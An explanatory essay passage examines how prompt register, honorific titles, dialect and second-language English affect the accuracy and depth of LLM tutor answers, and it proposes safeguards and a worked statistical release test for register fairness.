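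Sato did not compare titles with explicit requests. The nearest evidence comes from *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a study of dialect that tried several additions to exam questions. Asking GPT-4 Turbo to explain "as a professor" of the subject changed the Flesch reading ease of its explanations by at most 0.3 points. An explicit instruction about readability changed it by 2.0 points for questions in Standard American English and 7.3 for questions in African American English. However, giving a model the role of a professor is not quite the same as calling it "Professor", and an explanation that is easy to read can still be deep.

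Vague requests seem to get worse answers in ordinary use, too. Baek, Lee and Shin (2026), in *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, examined 16,447 requests for advice from public chat collections. In the largest collection, about one in six requests was long but contained little about what the user wanted. Models gave these requests shorter, vaguer replies, with fewer concrete recommendations and no clarifying questions. The pattern held within every group of topics and at every prompt length, but vagueness may not have caused it, because these users may also have had harder questions.

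Explicit requests, like titles, help only the people who know how to use them. A pupil who has never heard of a derivation won't ask for one. In *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale*, most users stated vague, high-level goals, and 41 percent of conversations were at the lowest level for breaking a task into steps. The tutor's default answer therefore matters more than the controls it offers.

### Dialect and second-language English

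Dialect is different from politeness. African American English has its own grammatical rules. For example, "He be working" means that he works regularly, not that he is working now. Its speakers can be polite or rude in it. Writing in another dialect takes a pupil much more effort than adding or dropping "please", and there is no good reason for a science question to require it.

Zhou and colleagues had a language model convert 2,850 multiple-choice questions from MMLU into African American English, following rules for 11 grammatical features. Seven models answered both versions and explained their reasoning. All seven were less accurate on the converted questions, and their explanations for those questions scored as easier to read on the Flesch formula.

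| Model | Science accuracy, Standard | Science accuracy, African American English | Reading ease, Standard | Reading ease, African American English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 82.1% | 74.5% | 40.5 | 48.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 63.2% | 57.4% | 46.4 | 51.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 63.1% | 54.4% | 46.9 | 58.0 |
| Llama 3.2 | 53.1% | 46.1% | 43.8 | 52.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 73.7% | 64.5% | 45.2 | 50.1 |
| Gemma 2 | 68.2% | 59.2% | 51.6 | 62.8 |
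| Mistral | 47.4% | 43.6% | 38.7 | 43.3 |

The average loss was about 7 points in science and mathematics, 11 in social science and 10 in the humanities. Answers also varied more from run to run. On 100 questions asked ten times each, GPT-4 Turbo was right 88 percent of the time in Standard English and 76 percent in African American English.

Converting the questions may have caused part of the loss. When the researchers converted questions back into Standard English, they found 93.7 percent semantic equivalence. If that means the conversion changed the meaning of about 6 percent of the questions, it could explain a good part of the 7-point drop. Native speakers rated the converter's output as realistic (8.0 out of 10), but they rated sentences written by GPT-4 rather than exam questions. All seven models are now old.

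The readability result is harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues describe the explanations as simpler and possibly less sophisticated, but the Flesch formula measures only word and sentence length. The explanations did not differ significantly in length. They may contain the same reasoning in shorter words, which could even help a learner. To find out, a subject expert would have to check which steps each explanation includes.

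A learner of English can be courteous and still write a request that is hard to follow. *Lost in Translation*, by Zhou and colleagues, found that the writing skills that went with better answers depended on the task. Grammar, spelling and punctuation made little difference when the prompt asked for a translation. The content and vocabulary of the prompt mattered less for editing a text or writing a personal message than for other tasks, and in fiction a richer vocabulary went with lower ratings.

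Across all tasks, the prompt's content and its spelling and punctuation mattered most. The study defined content as how well the prompt develops its ideas, and prompts at the lowest level were meant to contain vague or off-topic ones. Some of the weaker answers may therefore be due to missing information, which the writer could supply without better English. The study covered only the first reply, so a user could still get a better answer by asking again, though this would take longer.

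None of this evidence shows whether pupils learn less. Sato called in 2024 for studies that vary the register of pupils' questions and then test the pupils, but such studies are hard to find, if any exist. A classroom trial in Britain, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), shows what one could measure. Human tutors supervised messages drafted by LearnLM, Google's model for teaching, and the researchers tested whether pupils could apply what they had learned to a different topic. Pupils were 5.5 percentage points more likely to do so than with human tutoring alone, but the interval ran from −1.4 to 12.4. With that precision, the true difference would have to be about 10 points for an experiment to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Using an honorific title would probably have a much smaller effect than changing the tutor, so an experiment on titles would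 have to be much larger.

### Safeguards and what they cost

A developer can start with a system instruction, which is text the program sends to the model before every question. For a physics tutor it might read: "Explain at first-year university level. State when the law holds, derive it and work through one collision, whatever tone the pupil uses." This is easy to write, but it gives a thirteen-year-old and an engineering student the same lesson, and it produces longer, more expensive answers when a pupil wanted only one sentence. A menu of levels would solve the first problem and give pupils the control that Sato wants, with labels they can read.

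Instructions reduce the differences but don't remove them. In the dialect study, Zhou and colleagues combined several instructions, including one to act as an expert teacher and a reminder about dialect, and the accuracy gap shrank from 10.7 to 4.8 points for GPT-4 Turbo and from 6.8 to 2.9 for GPT-3.5. Having the model reason before it answers may also help. With GPT-3.5, the gap in reading ease between the dialects was 5.0 points when the model reasoned first and 9.7 when it had to justify an answer it had already given.

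The next safeguard is to rewrite each question in neutral wording before the model answers it. One call to a model removes titles, insults and slang, and a second call answers the rewritten question without seeing the original. This doubles the number of calls and delays the reply. The pupil's register may still affect the rewriter, which may also change the question's meaning. When people checked 100 of the translations in *Lost in Translation*, they gave them 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the meaning. Neutral rewriting within one language should be easier, but even a 1 percent error rate would distort 100 questions a day in a school system that handles 10,000.

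Rewriting a pupil's question can also remove the mistake that a tutor most needs to see. If a pupil asks, "so the heavy ball just keeps its momentum, right?", a rewriter might turn this into "Explain the conservation of momentum in a collision". The tutor would then give a correct lesson without mentioning that the heavy ball can lose momentum to the light one.

A checklist is applied to the answer instead of the question. For momentum, it could require the condition on outside forces, the direction of momentum, a derivation and an example, and rule out any claim that all collisions conserve kinetic energy. A second model compares the draft with the list and sends it back if something is missing. Suppose the derivation appears in 60 percent of drafts for formal questions and 40 percent of drafts for casual ones. If the checker catches 90 percent of the omissions and 95 percent of the revised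 drafts include the derivation, the shares rise to 94 and 91 percent, and the gap falls from 20 points to 3.

In this example, the tutor has to redraft 36 percent of the formal answers and 54 percent of the casual ones, so pupils who write casually would wait longer on average. Someone must also write a list for every topic, and a strict list makes every explanation follow the same pattern. People should compare the checker's decisions with their own before relying on it.

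### A release test with numbers

Before releasing a tutor, a developer can test the whole system with questions that differ only in register. To find out whether pupils get a correct derivation equally often, the test could run like this:

1. Fix the largest difference that counts as unimportant, for example 5 percentage points.
2. Write 150 physics questions that call for a derivation, each in a formal and a casual version with the same content. This makes 300 prompts.
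3. Send every prompt 20 times, in random order, through the complete tutor with its system instruction and checklist. This makes 6,000 answers, 3,000 for each register.
4. Mark whether each answer contains a correct derivation, without looking at the prompt.
5. Pass the tutor if the whole 95 percent confidence interval for the difference lies within 5 points of zero.

Suppose that about half the answers contain a derivation and that the effect of register varies between questions with a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error of the difference is then

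SE = √[(0.1² + 2 × 0.25 / 20) / 150] = 0.015,

or 1.5 points, and the interval extends 3 points in each direction. The tutor passes if the observed difference is below 2 points. If register has no effect on average, that happens about 81 percent of the time. Three possible results show how to read the test.

| Formal answers with a derivation | Casual answers with a derivation | Difference in points (95% interval) | Decision |
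|---|---|---|---|
| 1,740 (58.0%) | 1,695 (56.5%) | 1.5 (−1.5 to 4.5) | pass |
| 1,740 (58.0%) | 1,665 (55.5%) | 2.5 (−0.5 to 5.5) | undecided, add questions |
| 1,740 (58.0%) | 1,560 (52.0%) | 6.0 (3.0 to 9.0) | do not release, find the cause |

With only 20 questions and 150 answers to each prompt, the total would again be 6,000 answers, but the interval would extend about 5.1 points each way, so no tutor could pass.

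A third version of each question should explicitly ask for the derivation. These 3,000 extra answers would show whether the test can detect an expected change and provide the missing comparison between an explicit request and a polite one. Dialect and second-language English need their own versions, preferably written by people who use them, and each should be compared separately with the neutral question.

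Marking takes the most time. At three minutes per answer, one reader would need 300 hours to mark the 6,000 answers. A model could mark them all while two people independently check a random 300, which would take each of them 15 hours. The developer would have to repeat the test after every model update.

### Medicine, cars and customer service

Xia's study of patient records suggests that register has little effect on the diagnosis of common illnesses. However, the same safeguards carry different risks in medicine. Using a rewriter to turn "a heavy feeling in my chest" into a clinical term involves a medical judgement before the diagnosis begins. It is safer to keep the patient's words and use a checklist for the answer that covers the main symptom, when it began and the signs that call for urgent care.

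Tests of single answers also miss much of a high-stakes conversation. In *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale*, conversations about high-stakes tasks averaged 12.4 turns, compared with 6.5 for tasks with no lasting consequences. A release test for a medical assistant should therefore include whole conversations and record whether the assistant asks polite and blunt patients the same follow-up questions.

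Some assistants have the opposite problem of having to produce a particular register. A car assistant in Korea might use the formal *hapsyo* level for safety alerts and the friendlier *haeyo* level for directions. Jeong and colleagues told 11 models which level to use and counted an answer as wrong if even one sentence departed from it. Average compliance across the models was 85 percent at the intimate *hae* level, 65 percent at *hapsyo* and 47 percent at *haeyo*. At *haeyo*, the five models from Korean companies averaged 27 percent, compared with 64 percent for the other six.

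Poor comprehension doesn't explain these failures, because the same models interpreted drivers' indirect requests correctly more than 90 percent of the time. Telling a model what to do is clearer than hinting at it with a title, but given these failures, a developer still has to check that the model did it.

A company that offers customer service in Japanese, Korean or German may want every reply in formal language, but it must also give customers who write casually the same refund terms as those who write formally. These requirements are easier to check separately, first the facts in the reply and then its verb endings and pronouns. Otherwise a reply with perfect honorifics could pass even though it leaves out the refund deadline.

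### Courtesy and treating a model as a person

Many people say they are polite to chatbots. Moore (2026) reports in *70% of Brits say please or thank you when speaking to AI* that some also apologise. Cawley (2026) reports in *Don't get irrit-AI-ted* that a third of US chatbot users have sworn at or insulted one. But *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* classed only 5.6 percent of its Claude conversations as polite and 0.9 percent as rude.

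These figures can all be right, because a person who says "please" now and then counts as polite in a survey, though most of their conversations may be blunt. If 70 percent of users were polite in 8 percent of their conversations and the rest never were, 5.6 percent of all conversations would be polite. The surveys and the conversations also cover different groups of people, and a model labeled the conversations for politeness.

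*How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) describes a split between users who are polite to chatbots and those who find politeness unnecessary. The paper argues that a chatbot has no face (public self-image) to threaten, so it doesn't need politeness to cooperate. Saving resources is another argument against courtesy. Draft British guidance advises civil servants not to send needless thank-you messages after an answer, according to InternetUA's *Не дякуйте ШІ* (2026). Such a message triggers another reply, unlike a "please" inside a question.

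Sato warns that pupils may attribute understanding and emotions to a model that responds to honorifics. He also cites Jeon's finding that job titles can make AI agents seem more likeable and trustworthy. This added trust is a risk if the answers are no better. In Sato's experiment, GPT-3.5 still confused momentum with energy when the prompt called it *sensei*, and a pupil who thinks of the model as a teacher may be less likely to question its answers.

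The educator David Ross describes a related dilemma in *Should Students Be Polite to AI?* (Ross, 2026). He has stopped writing "please" in his own prompts but still writes it in front of students, because he thinks habits formed with chatbots carry over to people. Unless he explains this, students may conclude that the bot deserves courtesy for the same reason a person does. He expects punishing students for abusing a chatbot would strengthen that impression. His answer is to model courtesy and tell students it is practice for dealing with people.

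Schools could test whether titles have the effect that Sato fears by adapting the design of *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026). In that study, computer science students believed they were working with one human tutor and one AI tutor, but the same researcher played both. From the eleventh student on, the researcher did not know whether the student expected the human or the AI. A school could give every pupil the same chatbot, call it "Sensei" for half of them and "Physics program" for the rest, and include one wrong explanation to see which group questions it more often. The teacher would need to correct the error afterwards.
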